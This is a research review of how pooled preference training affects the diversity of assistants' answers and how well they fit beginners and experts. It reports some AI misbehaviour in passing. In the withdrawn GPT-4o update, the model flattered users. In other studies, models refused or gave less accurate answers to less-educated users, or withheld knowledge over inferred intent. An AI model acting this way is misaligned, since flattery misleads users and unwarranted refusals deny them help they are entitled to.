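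Some direct evidence suggests that expertise changes judgments. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared experts whose knowledge closely matched a question with experts whose knowledge matched it less closely. The closely matched experts agreed with an automatic judge about an answer's relevance 54.7% of the time, and the others 43.3%. Closer expertise made little difference to judgments of completeness or citations. When the closely matched experts reviewed their disagreements with the judge, they generally called them subjective instead of changing their minds. But both groups were experts, so the comparison can't show how much a beginner's judgment would differ.

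### A dataset that could separate the causes

Developers could test these explanations with a dataset that combines repeated judgments, a tie option and a record of each reader's knowledge of the subject. Suppose beginners and experts in equal numbers compare a plain and a technical explanation, and each explanation wins half the time. The invented figures below show how often two judgments would differ under three explanations of that split, if people with a firm taste follow it 90% of the time:

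| Explanation | Same reader twice | Two readers at the same level | A beginner and an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners want the plain answer and experts the technical one | 18% | 18% | 82% |
| Both tastes are equally common at each level | 18% | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Ordinary binary labels would look the same in all three cases. With the extra information, a jump between the first and second columns would show lasting differences among readers at the same level, and a jump between the second and third would show differences associated with expertise. The tie option would help explain the bottom row, because people who don't mind which answer they get would tend to use it, while people who make up a preference on the spot would still pick a winner.

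This need not be expensive if the aim is to measure averages over a whole dataset, since about 400 independent comparisons of each kind would estimate each rate to within five percentage points. Readers should judge answers to questions they actually have, so that their own needs are relevant, and should repeat the judgment weeks later with the answers in reverse order.

MultiPref already has some of the necessary information. *ResponseRank* describes two of the four annotators on each pair of answers as experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and the other two as ordinary crowdworkers. Each pair therefore gives two comparisons between annotators of the same level and four between an expert and a crowdworker. If expertise matters, the mixed comparisons should show more disagreement. Without repeated judgments, though, the data can't show how much of the remaining disagreement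 would last. A degree also describes the annotator, who may know much more or much less than the person who asked the question.

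## Does training on pooled comparisons make assistants more uniform?

Pooled labels narrow what an assistant says only if the reward model scores a disputed pair about as confidently as an undisputed one, the assistant's answers become more alike, and the preference training causes that change. The evidence is strongest for the first of these conditions and weakest for the last.

### How reward models score divided pairs

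Zhang and colleagues, who catalogued the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, also tested whether the predictions of ordinary reward models reflect that disagreement. They trained models based on Llama 3 8B, some on only the majority's choice for each pair and others on every annotator's label, then ran them on pairs held back from training. For each pair, they used the Bradley-Terry formula to compute the predicted chance that people would prefer the answer the model scored higher. This figure can't fall below 50%, and it measures the model's confidence, not its accuracy.

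| Annotators' judgments | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every label | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most called a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Divided | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Divided, with strong preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

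On MultiPref, the models' confidence was as high for divided pairs as for agreed ones, and highest where annotators had strong opposing preferences. On HelpSteer2, it was only slightly lower for divided pairs. Confidence was lower for ties, so it partly identified answers that people found equally good, but it did not distinguish a clear winner from a real dispute. One likely reason is that strongly disputed pairs often contain very different answers, such as a long one and a short one, and the model responds to the large difference by strongly favouring one answer.

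Training on every label made the model less confident about all pairs, including those where everyone agreed and its prediction should be close to 100%. A prediction of 66% is reasonable for a pair that divided people, but the model predicted almost the same for pairs they agreed on. Later training can also turn that modest preference into near-certainty.

Each group contained 69 to 298 pairs, so differences of a few points mean little. Zhang and colleagues also found that language models acting as judges consistently picked a winner when people disagreed, which suggests the problem isn't limited to models that output a single number.

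### How alike the answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured the uniformity of assistants' answers on a large scale. The researchers had GPT-4o sort 37,426 short English requests to GPT-4 from WildChat, which produced Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,070 open-ended queries. GPT-4o labelled 58% of these as creative writing and 24% as requests to explain a concept, and some queries received both labels.

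The researchers tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. Each model wrote 50 answers to each of 100 queries, at settings that allow plenty of randomness. The researchers converted every answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a query had an average similarity above 0.8. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. With a sampling method designed to increase variety, 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

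Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise a range of phone cases. Two versions of Qwen wrote identical mottos for a page about success and wealth.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same prompt are bound to look similar. When they paired answers to one prompt that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They also dispute the best-known example from Jiang and colleagues, in which 25 models' metaphors about time appear to form two clusters, one around rivers and one around weavers. Their own analyses did not find two clusters. Jiang and colleagues now describe the figure for random pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

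The objection weakens the case for the 0.8 threshold but probably doesn't explain the whole result. If most answers to a prompt expressed different ideas, fewer than a third of the pairs would pass 0.8, and an average above 0.8 should be unusual. This comparison is rough because one figure counts pairs and the other counts averages. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the effect is real.

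A better baseline is what people write in reply to the same prompt. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) used this baseline for 23 models in 13 languages. Answers from a single model were more alike than answers from different people in 271 of the 299 combinations of model and language, after correction for the number of tests. Basque was the only language in which the human answers were more alike. Comparing one model with many people matches how assistants are used, because thousands of users put the same question to one model, although one person asked 50 times would also repeat themselves. Similarity averaged 0.857 within a model and 0.750 between models, so switching models restores some variety.

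Repetition is easy to see in small choices, such as characters' names. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages and found that names such as Elara and Elias kept recurring. With ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average, as would happen if the model chose evenly among about 14 names.

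### Scores for answers that people rate alike

Infinity-Chat also includes 31,250 human labels: 18,750 ratings of single answers and 12,500 comparisons, with 25 people judging each item. Jiang and colleagues compared these labels with scores from language models, reward models and models acting as judges. All three kinds of score matched people's average judgments less well when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. The researchers conclude that a reward model can give very different scores to answers that people value equally, which would lead training to favour one of them for no good reason.

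Some of this drop is a statistical artefact. A correlation falls when the items are more alike, even if the scores are just as accurate. Suppose a reward model's score equals people's average rating plus an independent error, and the correlation is 0.60. Among answers whose average ratings have half the variance, the same errors would give a correlation of 0.47. When raters disagree, their average rating also tends to fall near the middle of the scale, which narrows the range of averages. The result therefore shows that automatic scores are a poor guide to choosing between acceptable answers, but it does not show that the scores are less accurate on such answers.

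None of this establishes why the answers are alike. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the repetition comes from pretraining data, post-training, memorisation or contamination of one model's data by another's output.

### The same model before and after training

To find the cause, researchers can compare versions of one model saved before and after each stage of post-training, from the imitation of example answers (supervised fine-tuning) to DPO and reinforcement learning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did this with Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They took 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, made a similar comparison for poems by Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model. As a share of the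 base model's variety, the results were:

| Model | After imitation | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, which reasons before answering | 38% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly | 62% | 39% |
| Tulu 3 | 46% | 24% |

In every case, the imitation stage removed more variety than DPO did. DPO removed roughly half of the remaining variety in Tulu 3 and more than a third in Olmo 3 Instruct. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then changed the Olmo 3 figures by only about five points. When Olmo 3 was trained directly with reinforcement learning, without imitation or DPO, it kept 93% of its variety.

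Karouzos and colleagues think that the training data matters more than the method. The Think version was trained to imitate just two other models. The Instruct version was trained on data from several sources and lost less diversity at that stage, even though it started from the already narrowed Think version. Instruct's preference data included pairs judged by a GPT model, so its loss of diversity after DPO can't be attributed to human annotators alone.

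On story prompts, the Think version's variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, even though its variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The number of effectively different stories among the 16 dropped from 6.9 to about 2.6. Judges still preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, so losing it does no harm. On six tasks with checkable results, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much narrowing remained among correct answers. On one programming test, 38% of the fall in variety was narrowing among correct programs, and the rest came from removing wrong ones. On a test of following instructions, 83% was narrowing among correct answers. Explanations and stories have no such check, so the split for open-ended tasks is unknown.

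Other studies also find that much of the change happens before any preference training. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had two model families write short stories at each stage of training and measured how predictable the stories were to a model from the other family. After imitation training, the stories were 9% less surprising in one family and 25% less in the other, and DPO made them no more predictable. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, made base models converge through prompting alone. They conclude that models probably learn the uniformity in pretraining and that imitation training then reveals and amplifies it.

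*The Alignment Tax* (2026) attributes the uniformity to alignment instead. It compared the base and finished versions of Qwen3-14B, using ten answers from each to 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. All ten answers fell into one group on 1% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the finished one. But the comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't separate the effects of imitation from those of preference training. Many of the questions also have a correct answer, and agreeing on it would be an improvement.

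Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, used a more controlled task. They asked models to produce options at stated frequencies, such as one option 70% of the time and another 30%, and measured the share of probability the models misplaced. For OLMo-2, this error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after imitation, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, so DPO added about as much error as imitation. But the error also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in a Mistral model whose published recipe has no RLHF stage, which means preference training isn't necessary for the effect. Extra training alone doesn't cause it either, since a Qwen model did no worse than its base after continued pretraining.

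Preference training can reduce variety, but the size of the effect depends on the model and the task. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Robert Kirk and colleagues in which RLHF made summaries less varied but had no meaningful effect on variety in instruction following.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of pooling, either. A direct test would train the same model on equal numbers of comparisons from annotators who agree and from annotators who don't. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreed labels should make the model's answers more uniform, because they produce larger gaps between scores. If so, the problem with pooling is that it produces uniformity where readers want different things, even if it produces less uniformity than agreed labels do.

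### Whether annotators favour familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues trace the loss of variety to a preference that annotators share. They argue that people favour text that is familiar and easy to predict, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have found, for instance, that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to believe statements that are easy to process. As a measure of familiarity, the researchers use the probability that a base model gives to the text, and they write an answer's score as

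score = true usefulness + α × log(starting probability)

where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this score into the formula for the optimal assistant gives each answer a probability proportional to

(starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true usefulness / β)

When several answers are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative frequencies. Any positive α makes the power greater than 1, so common answers become more common. Suppose a model opens a story one way 60% of the time and another, equally good way 40% of the time. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, the power is 6.7 and the trained assistant uses the more common opening 94% of the time. This would happen even if every annotator had the same tastes.

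One test for the bias used 6,874 pairs of answers from the HelpSteer dataset in which both answers had the same correctness rating. The more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. In samples of 2,500 pairs from other preference datasets, people preferred the more predictable answer 54% to 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

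Annotators seem to lean toward predictable text, although the reason is less clear. Matching answers on correctness doesn't control for clarity, and a well-organised explanation may be both easier to read and easier for a model to predict. A beginner who prefers familiar words may do so because they are easier to understand.

The claim that this bias causes a collapse in variety is harder to accept. The formula uses the probability of a whole answer, but the researchers estimated α from log-probabilities per token (a word or part of one). If annotators respond to how familiar an answer reads on average, the α in the formula has to be divided by the answer's length in tokens. For two openings of 100 tokens each, the power then falls from 6.7 to about 1.06, and the more common opening's share rises only from 60% to 61%. Typicality bias also can't directly explain a loss of variety during imitation,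 before the model sees any comparisons. It could contribute indirectly, since developers often take the example answers from models that have already had preference training.

Nik Khah and Bahreini found little sign that models trained on such labels pass the bias on when they act as judges. When the judges were asked which of two stories was better, training did not raise any judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story by even one percentage point over its base model's, though the study could not rule out an increase of up to about five points for the most unequal pairs. Training did make the judges more sensitive to length and to the order of the stories. When asked which text was more creative, one judge preferred a story's words in scrambled order to the story itself 87% of the time.

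### Models that are too varied, and variety that survives

Language models can be more or less uniform than people, depending on the model and the task. Skobelev and colleagues divided how often two of a model's answers match by how often two people's answers match, so a ratio above 1 means the model is more uniform. If people split 60-40 on a survey question, two of them chosen at random agree 52% of the time. A model that always gives the majority's answer matches itself 100% of the time, so its ratio is 1.9. Three of the four small instruction-tuned models tested had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 across three large social surveys. For programming problems, the researchers compared the structure of programs and found ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models' solutions varied more than people's.

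Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved the ratios toward 1, whether they started above or below it. The researchers also prove that the gap between the two matching rates can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human answers to the model's. A model that closely reproduces the human distribution must therefore give answers about as varied as the human ones.

This shows that language models and fine-tuning don't inherently produce uniformity, but preference training still might. Skobelev and colleagues trained on samples of what people said, so the aim was to reproduce the range of answers. Training on comparisons rewards the highest-scoring answers, and the researchers accept that any narrowing this causes would persist however much preference data a developer collected.

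Trained models can also describe alternatives they rarely produce. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to give one option 70% of the time and another 30%, it gave the first in all 200 calls. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. Yet when they asked it to describe the 70/30 distribution in a single reply, it gave the right figures.

Users can recover some of this hidden range by changing the request. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking for several answers together with their probabilities. With this prompt, Tulu 3 kept 67% of its base model's variety in poems after DPO, compared with 24% for an ordinary request. Human raters scored the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for ordinary requests, 2.93 when the prompt asked for five jokes, and 3.01 when it also asked for probabilities. The probabilities therefore added very little for jokes, though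 they helped more with poems and stories. For character names, a procedure that asks for several sets of names and avoids overused ones cut the chance of a repeated name from 7.3% to 0.4%. A fixed list of banned names did not work, because the models overused other names instead.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is used cannot solve the problem alone, but they tested only switching off the model's reasoning. The prompting results suggest that the model retains much of the variety. That variety is little help to someone who types a plain question and reads the first answer.

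### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A well-known case of user feedback changing an assistant for everyone is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In its early assessment, OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including those to memory and the use of fresher data, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

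Users give a thumbs rating to one answer without seeing an alternative, so these ratings are not binary preferences, and they come only from users who choose to click. OpenAI listed side-by-side comparisons separately, as one of the measures in its test of the update with a small group of users. Those users seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

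The case is good evidence that optimising for many users' approval can make an assistant worse in a way that the approval doesn't reveal. It is weaker evidence about uniformity, because a flattering assistant tells two people with opposite opinions that each is right, so its answers may differ more from user to user than an honest assistant's would. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It added that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference", and promised a choice of default personalities.

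### Variety is not the same as fit

The flattering update adapted to its users and still served them badly. The reverse is also possible, because an assistant can give everyone the same answer and serve them well. In the worked example, with its 60% beginners and 40% experts, uniformity and usefulness come apart:

| Assistant | Chance that two random readers get the same explanation | Average usefulness |
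|---|---|---|
| Picks one of the three at random | 33% | 0.63 |
| Trained on pooled labels, with a beta of 0.1 | 87% | 0.62 |
| Always gives the layered answer | 100% | 0.90 |
| Gives beginners the plain answer and experts the technical one | 52% | 1.00 |

An assistant trained on pooled comparisons is far more uniform than one that chooses at random, but its average usefulness is almost the same. The most uniform assistant in the table is much more useful than both.

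Most studies of uniformity measure how much a model's answers differ when it gets the same question many times. That is the right test for story ideas or names, where a user benefits from seeing several possibilities. It can mislead for explanations, because an assistant that gave every beginner the same clear account would score worse than one that switched at random between plain words and equations. To measure how well explanations fit their readers, researchers have to change the reader and check whether the answer changes too.

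## Do assistants fit their answers to beginners and experts?

An assistant can fail a beginner in three ways. It may write badly for beginners even when someone asks for a beginner's explanation, it may not notice that the reader is a beginner, or it may write at the right level without teaching the reader anything. Researchers have tested real assistants for each of these failures.

### Writing for a named level

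Joshi, He and colleagues (2025), in *ELI-WHY*, built a set of 13,392 questions such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?" They had GPT-4 explain the answers to adults with an elementary, high school or graduate education. People acting as teachers read the explanations for 400 of the questions and said which level each one suited, without knowing the level GPT-4 had aimed for. Three people judged each explanation, and their majority verdict matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Most explanations seemed to suit readers with a high school education, whatever the intended level.

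For comparison, the researchers picked explanations from the web for 40 of the questions, using Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum for the elementary level and research papers for the graduate level. The judges matched 79% of these to the intended level. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but it may overstate the difference in skill. The web explanations came from sources written for one audience, so judges could tell the level from the style. GPT-4 was told to leave out ornamental words, partly because it kept adding details such as children playing in a park to its elementary explanations, which judges could have used as clues.

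In a second study, people at each education level rated whether the explanations told them something new and connected with what they already knew. On average, they found GPT-4's explanations 20% less suited to their needs than the human-selected ones.

That version of GPT-4 dates from 2023. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, tested later models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model wrote five versions of an answer to each of 98 scientific queries, for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. The researchers then checked whether three measures rose at every step:

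- jargon, the share of words outside a list of 3,000 familiar ones
- information, the number of separate facts, as counted by GPT-4.1
- length, in characters

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on jargon, which rose at all four steps for 46% of queries. The information in its answers rose at all four steps for 33%. Length was much easier to control, and DeepSeek-V3.1 got it right for 99% of queries.

These scores are better than they look, because if the five versions came in random order, jargon would rise at every step only once in 120 times. The models also did worst at the top of the scale, where the levels are hardest to tell apart. Between the versions for a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher, Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased the jargon for only 55% of queries, and it isn't obvious that a human writer would do so more often. But the inconsistency remained when the researchers widened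 the range to span from a child to an expert. The jargon measure is also crude, since it would count "Schrödinger" as jargon even in the child's version.

Instructions about tone can also make it harder to tell which reader an explanation is meant for. In *Mind the Prompt*, Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026) had language models explain work plans for teams of robots and people to AI experts, to specialists in finance or administration, and to non-experts. Five computer scientists tried to identify the intended reader of 72 explanations. They succeeded 49.8% of the time for a construction project and 62.4% for a farming one. In the farming project, explanations for non-experts were the hardest to recognise, at 23%. One likely reason is that the researchers combined every kind of reader with every tone, so half of the prompts for non-expert explanations also asked for a technical, formal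 tone.

### When nobody names a level

Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, studied what an assistant does without such instructions, using 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. GPT-4 Turbo read the users' messages and labelled 64% of users as novices in the topic and 7% as proficient or expert. It labelled 77% of Copilot's messages as proficient or expert. It also judged, from Copilot's messages alone, what level of user the answers seemed to address. That level was higher than the user's own in 57% of conversations and lower in 4%.

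So Copilot's answers were often too advanced for the user and seldom too basic. This is the opposite of the worked example, where a majority of beginners led pooled training to favour the plain answer. Copilot's annotators may have known more than its users, or people may prefer answers that look expert. The cause could also be the text the model first learned from or the instructions Microsoft gave it, rather than preference training. None of the studies in this section compares the same model before and after training on binary preferences, so they cannot show whether such training caused the poor fit between answer and reader.

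The labels also mix how much expertise an answer shows with how easy it is to read. A physicist's explanation of Schrödinger's cat for a child, for example, could show expert knowledge and still be easy to read. This may be why expert answers were associated with higher satisfaction at every level of user, although novices wrote more when Copilot answered at a novice's or beginner's level. These links are only correlations, and a model estimated the satisfaction scores from the conversations.

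A single question often doesn't reveal who is asking. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) asked GPT-4o to judge a user's expertise from an exam question the user had sent. It answered "unknown" for 28% of questions from a hard multi-subject test and for 83% from a school science test. When it gave a different answer, that answer often changed on a repeat run. "Unknown" was arguably the right answer, since anyone can paste in an exam question.

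Pasted text can reverse the usual signs of expertise. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant for a business data platform. In ordinary use, experts wrote longer queries with more product jargon than intermediate users did. But when people used the assistant during a timed exam, novices' queries averaged 20 words to experts' 11 and contained more jargon. Many novices had copied the exam questions almost word for word, although the instructions told them not to. An assistant that inferred expertise from wording would have given the novices denser answers than the experts.

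### Watching people type

*ExPerT* adds evidence from how people type. The researchers recorded 1,270 queries from 40 students working on tasks in chemistry, computer science and business. For each query, the students rated their own expertise from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). The system measures how long they held each key, the gaps between keys, typing speed and use of backspace, and summarises most of these measurements for each word. Experts tended to type technical terms faster and more evenly.

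GPT-4.1 predicts the level for a new query from its wording and typing data, alongside ten earlier queries from the same person, each with the level that person reported. The average error was 0.40 of a level, compared with 0.49 using wording alone and 0.79 using typing alone. The best earlier method had an error of 1.16, so the paper reports a 66% reduction.

That comparison is generous, because always guessing "novice" would already beat the earlier methods. Students called themselves novices for 651 of the 1,270 queries, so that guess would have an average error of about 0.95 across the dataset. Most of the improvement beyond that baseline probably comes from the ten labelled examples, since adding typing to wording reduces the error by only 0.09 of a level. Accuracy fell when the examples came from other people, so the system works best for people who have already stated their level ten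 times.

When the assistant fitted its answers to the level of expertise students had reported, their average satisfaction rose from 3.71 to 4.36 out of 5. In a follow-up, 16 of the students rated three answers to each of 522 earlier queries. Answers written without a level averaged 3.59, those based on the reported level 4.01, and those based on the predicted level 3.98. The last two did not differ significantly, so predicting the level satisfied students about as well as using the one they reported. But typing records can identify a person, and a motor impairment or an unfamiliar keyboard could make an expert look hesitant.

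### Asking before answering

Cao and Huang's system instead asks users about their knowledge. It first drafts an answer and maps the concepts a reader would need to understand it. After questioning the user, it fills in a form covering, among other things, what they know and how they reason. It uses the form to assign one of five levels, then writes the final answer. The system learned what to ask and how to phrase it by practising on simulated users, some of whom refused to reply. It needed 1.2 questions on average.

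| Who played the user | Model | Correct level, hard test | Correct level, school science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | GPT-4o | 77% | 87% |
| Language model | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77% | 79% |
| Graduate students | GPT-4o | 69% | 77% |
| Graduate students | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67% | 56% |

Methods that asked the user nothing scored 16% to 22%, about the same as guessing among five levels. This is expected, because a user at any level could have sent the same question. Asking the user one or two questions recovers much of the missing information.

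The effect on the answers is less clear. With simulated users, GPT-4o's answers scored 3.83 out of 5 for suiting the user on the hard test, up from 3.69 with direct prompting, and 3.87 on school science, up from 3.67. GPT-4o's factual accuracy stayed the same, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 4.26 to 4.08 on the hard test. The model playing the user scored suitability, and another model scored factual accuracy.

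A model told to act as a beginner may perform far better than a real beginner. *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (2026) gave a model personas with different levels of skill at reading charts. The low-skill personas answered 75% of questions correctly from images of the charts and 98% when they received the charts as text, while people averaged about 65%. The low-skill personas often did as well as the high-skill ones or better. A simulated beginner could therefore approve an explanation that a real beginner would not understand.

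Cao and Huang also had ten graduate students in computer science and AI play users at all five levels. The students rated the system's answers 4.6 to 4.7 for comprehensibility, compared with 3.3 to 3.5 for a method that guessed the level from past conversations. But they were guessing how clear each answer would be to the user they were playing, so the ratings don't show that a real beginner would understand it.

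### What readers actually understood

The largest controlled test, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), examined simpler text in general. Google researchers randomly gave 4,563 people either original texts or versions simplified by a language model. The 31 texts covered subjects such as medicine, law and finance. People who read the simplified versions scored 3.9 percentage points higher on comprehension questions and rated the reading 0.33 points easier on a five-point scale. Random assignment makes this good evidence that simplification helped, but it isn't evidence for fitting answers to individuals, because everyone in the simplified group got the same version of a given text.

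In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people without medical training each read three expert-written summaries of medical research. For three other topics, they asked a chatbot at least three questions, and it then wrote a summary based on those questions. Their average comprehension score was 9.03 with the expert-written summaries and 9.83 with the personalised ones, a difference of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Twenty-seven people did better with the personalised summaries and 13 did worse.

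Personalisation may not explain all of that gain, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The conversation gave people more time with the material, and the personalised summaries always came last. The two kinds of summary also differed in length and style.

The same study gives a reason to distrust satisfaction scores. People rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities they were asked about, including how well the summary matched their knowledge. Yet their ratings were barely related to their scores on the comprehension questions, with no correlation stronger than 0.08 in either direction. A developer who trained an assistant on such ratings could make readers feel better informed without teaching them more.

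In the exam study by Li and colleagues, the assistant adapted its answers to each person's level in one of two sets of eight questions. It gave novices more detail, examples and steps, and gave experts shorter, more technical answers. On questions where people used the assistant, their average score was 62.0% with adapted answers and 58.1% without. Novices and experts scored higher with adapted answers, but intermediate users scored lower. The analysis included 13 people and the difference was less than one question per set, so this is weak evidence of any effect.

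Time pressure seems to have mattered more. Participants found the adapted assistant more mentally demanding and its answers slightly harder to understand, perhaps because novices received longer answers and had to wait for them. When four of the novices later compared adapted and ordinary answers to their own queries at leisure, they found the adapted answer more understandable 86% of the time. A label such as "novice" doesn't capture that the same beginner may want a full explanation one day and a short answer another.

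Vázquez and colleagues had 32 participants read an explanation of a robot plan, choose the tone, detail and format they preferred, and read a new version. Most said the new version helped them understand the plan better, but the study did not test their understanding. Everyone was also reading about the same plan for the second time, which could have helped by itself. Ratings of the explanations were mixed. For the construction plan, six of the 13 non-experts rated the level of detail higher in the new version and six rated it lower.

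### When a low level brings worse answers

A plain explanation should use easier words and leave out some detail, but it should still be accurate. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) found that three leading models of the time gave less accurate and less truthful answers to users with less education or weaker English, and more often refused to answer them.

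Writing style can have a similar effect. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote test questions in the styles of invented people. Across several models and tasks, performance fell by up to 25% when the person had not finished high school. Part of the drop could come from misunderstanding if the rewritten questions were less clear, so it doesn't prove that the models gave some people less because they seemed less capable.

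Models sometimes deliberately withhold information. *Who's Asking?* (2025) examined 2,000 cases in which a description of the user changed whether the answer was correct. In 229 of them, the model explicitly withheld knowledge because of what it inferred about the user's intentions. The model was likely to refuse a user described as a skilled safecracker, even on unrelated questions. The researchers chose these cases because the answers had changed, so they can't show how often models withhold information. Suspicion of a safecracker is also different from low expectations of a beginner.

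The direction of the bias also varies. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) tested how well models predict the harmful effects of drugs. One medical model, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, was more accurate for people described as less educated and less accurate for postgraduates. All these studies used descriptions or writing styles that researchers invented, so they show that models react to such cues but not how much this harms real users.

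Adapting an answer can introduce errors even without prejudice, because plain explanations often add material that the source doesn't contain. Chan and colleagues had five models write medical summaries with and without a profile of the reader. When GPT-5.2 received the profile, the factual support score for its added explanations fell from 0.64 to 0.51. A model checked the explanations against five excerpts from medical literature, so an unsupported explanation wasn't necessarily false. Even small losses of accuracy can cancel the benefit of adapting. In the worked example, the plain answer is worth 1 to a beginner and the layered one 0.9, so the plain answer would lose its advantage if one in ten were wrong and therefore worthless.

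### A layered answer, a question or a level control

The layered answer has some experimental support. In *I don't know anything about laptops!*, Schott, Hienert and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 251 people to one of four versions of a chatbot that gave laptop-buying advice. The basic version gave only specifications, such as 8 to 16 GB of RAM. The other three added a category such as "mid-range", a plain sentence about what RAM does, or both. Novices who received the plain sentence found the advice more helpful and felt they had learned more. Experts' ratings did not differ significantly between versions.

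This fits the assumption that a layered answer does experts little harm, but it doesn't prove that it does none. If novices and experts were spread evenly, each version had about 31 experts, and a comparison of two groups that size would often miss a moderate difference. The chatbot also followed a script and added only one sentence at a time, and experts might object more to three paragraphs of basic explanation. *Know Your Audience* (2024) offers further support from summaries of research. It found that readers who knew least about a topic rated simple versions much easier to read and understand, while those who knew most rated simple and complex versions about the same.

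Asking people their level first can produce a closer fit. In the worked example, the assistant must get the level right 90% of the time to match the layered answer, and the effort of replying raises that threshold. The graduate students' conversations gave a correct level 56% to 77% of the time. The gap is smaller than it looks, because those figures are for five levels and being one level out may do little harm. The satisfaction scores in *ExPerT* suggest that simply letting people pick their level works well, although nobody has compared this with Cao and Huang's longer method.

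A level control lets the reader adjust an answer after the assistant gives it. Panigrahi and August gave 16 people, mostly academics, a five-level slider and had them explore scientific topics they knew little about. Thirteen valued the flexibility. When they moved the slider down, all 16 wanted less jargon and 13 wanted less information. With an ordinary chat window, seven ended up typing the level they wanted into their prompts.

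A control also lets the same person ask for more or less as their needs change, which would have suited the novices in the timed exam. But it depends on the model producing versions that differ clearly, and ten of the 16 wanted the levels to be more distinct. It also depends on people using it, because anyone who leaves the slider alone gets the starting level.
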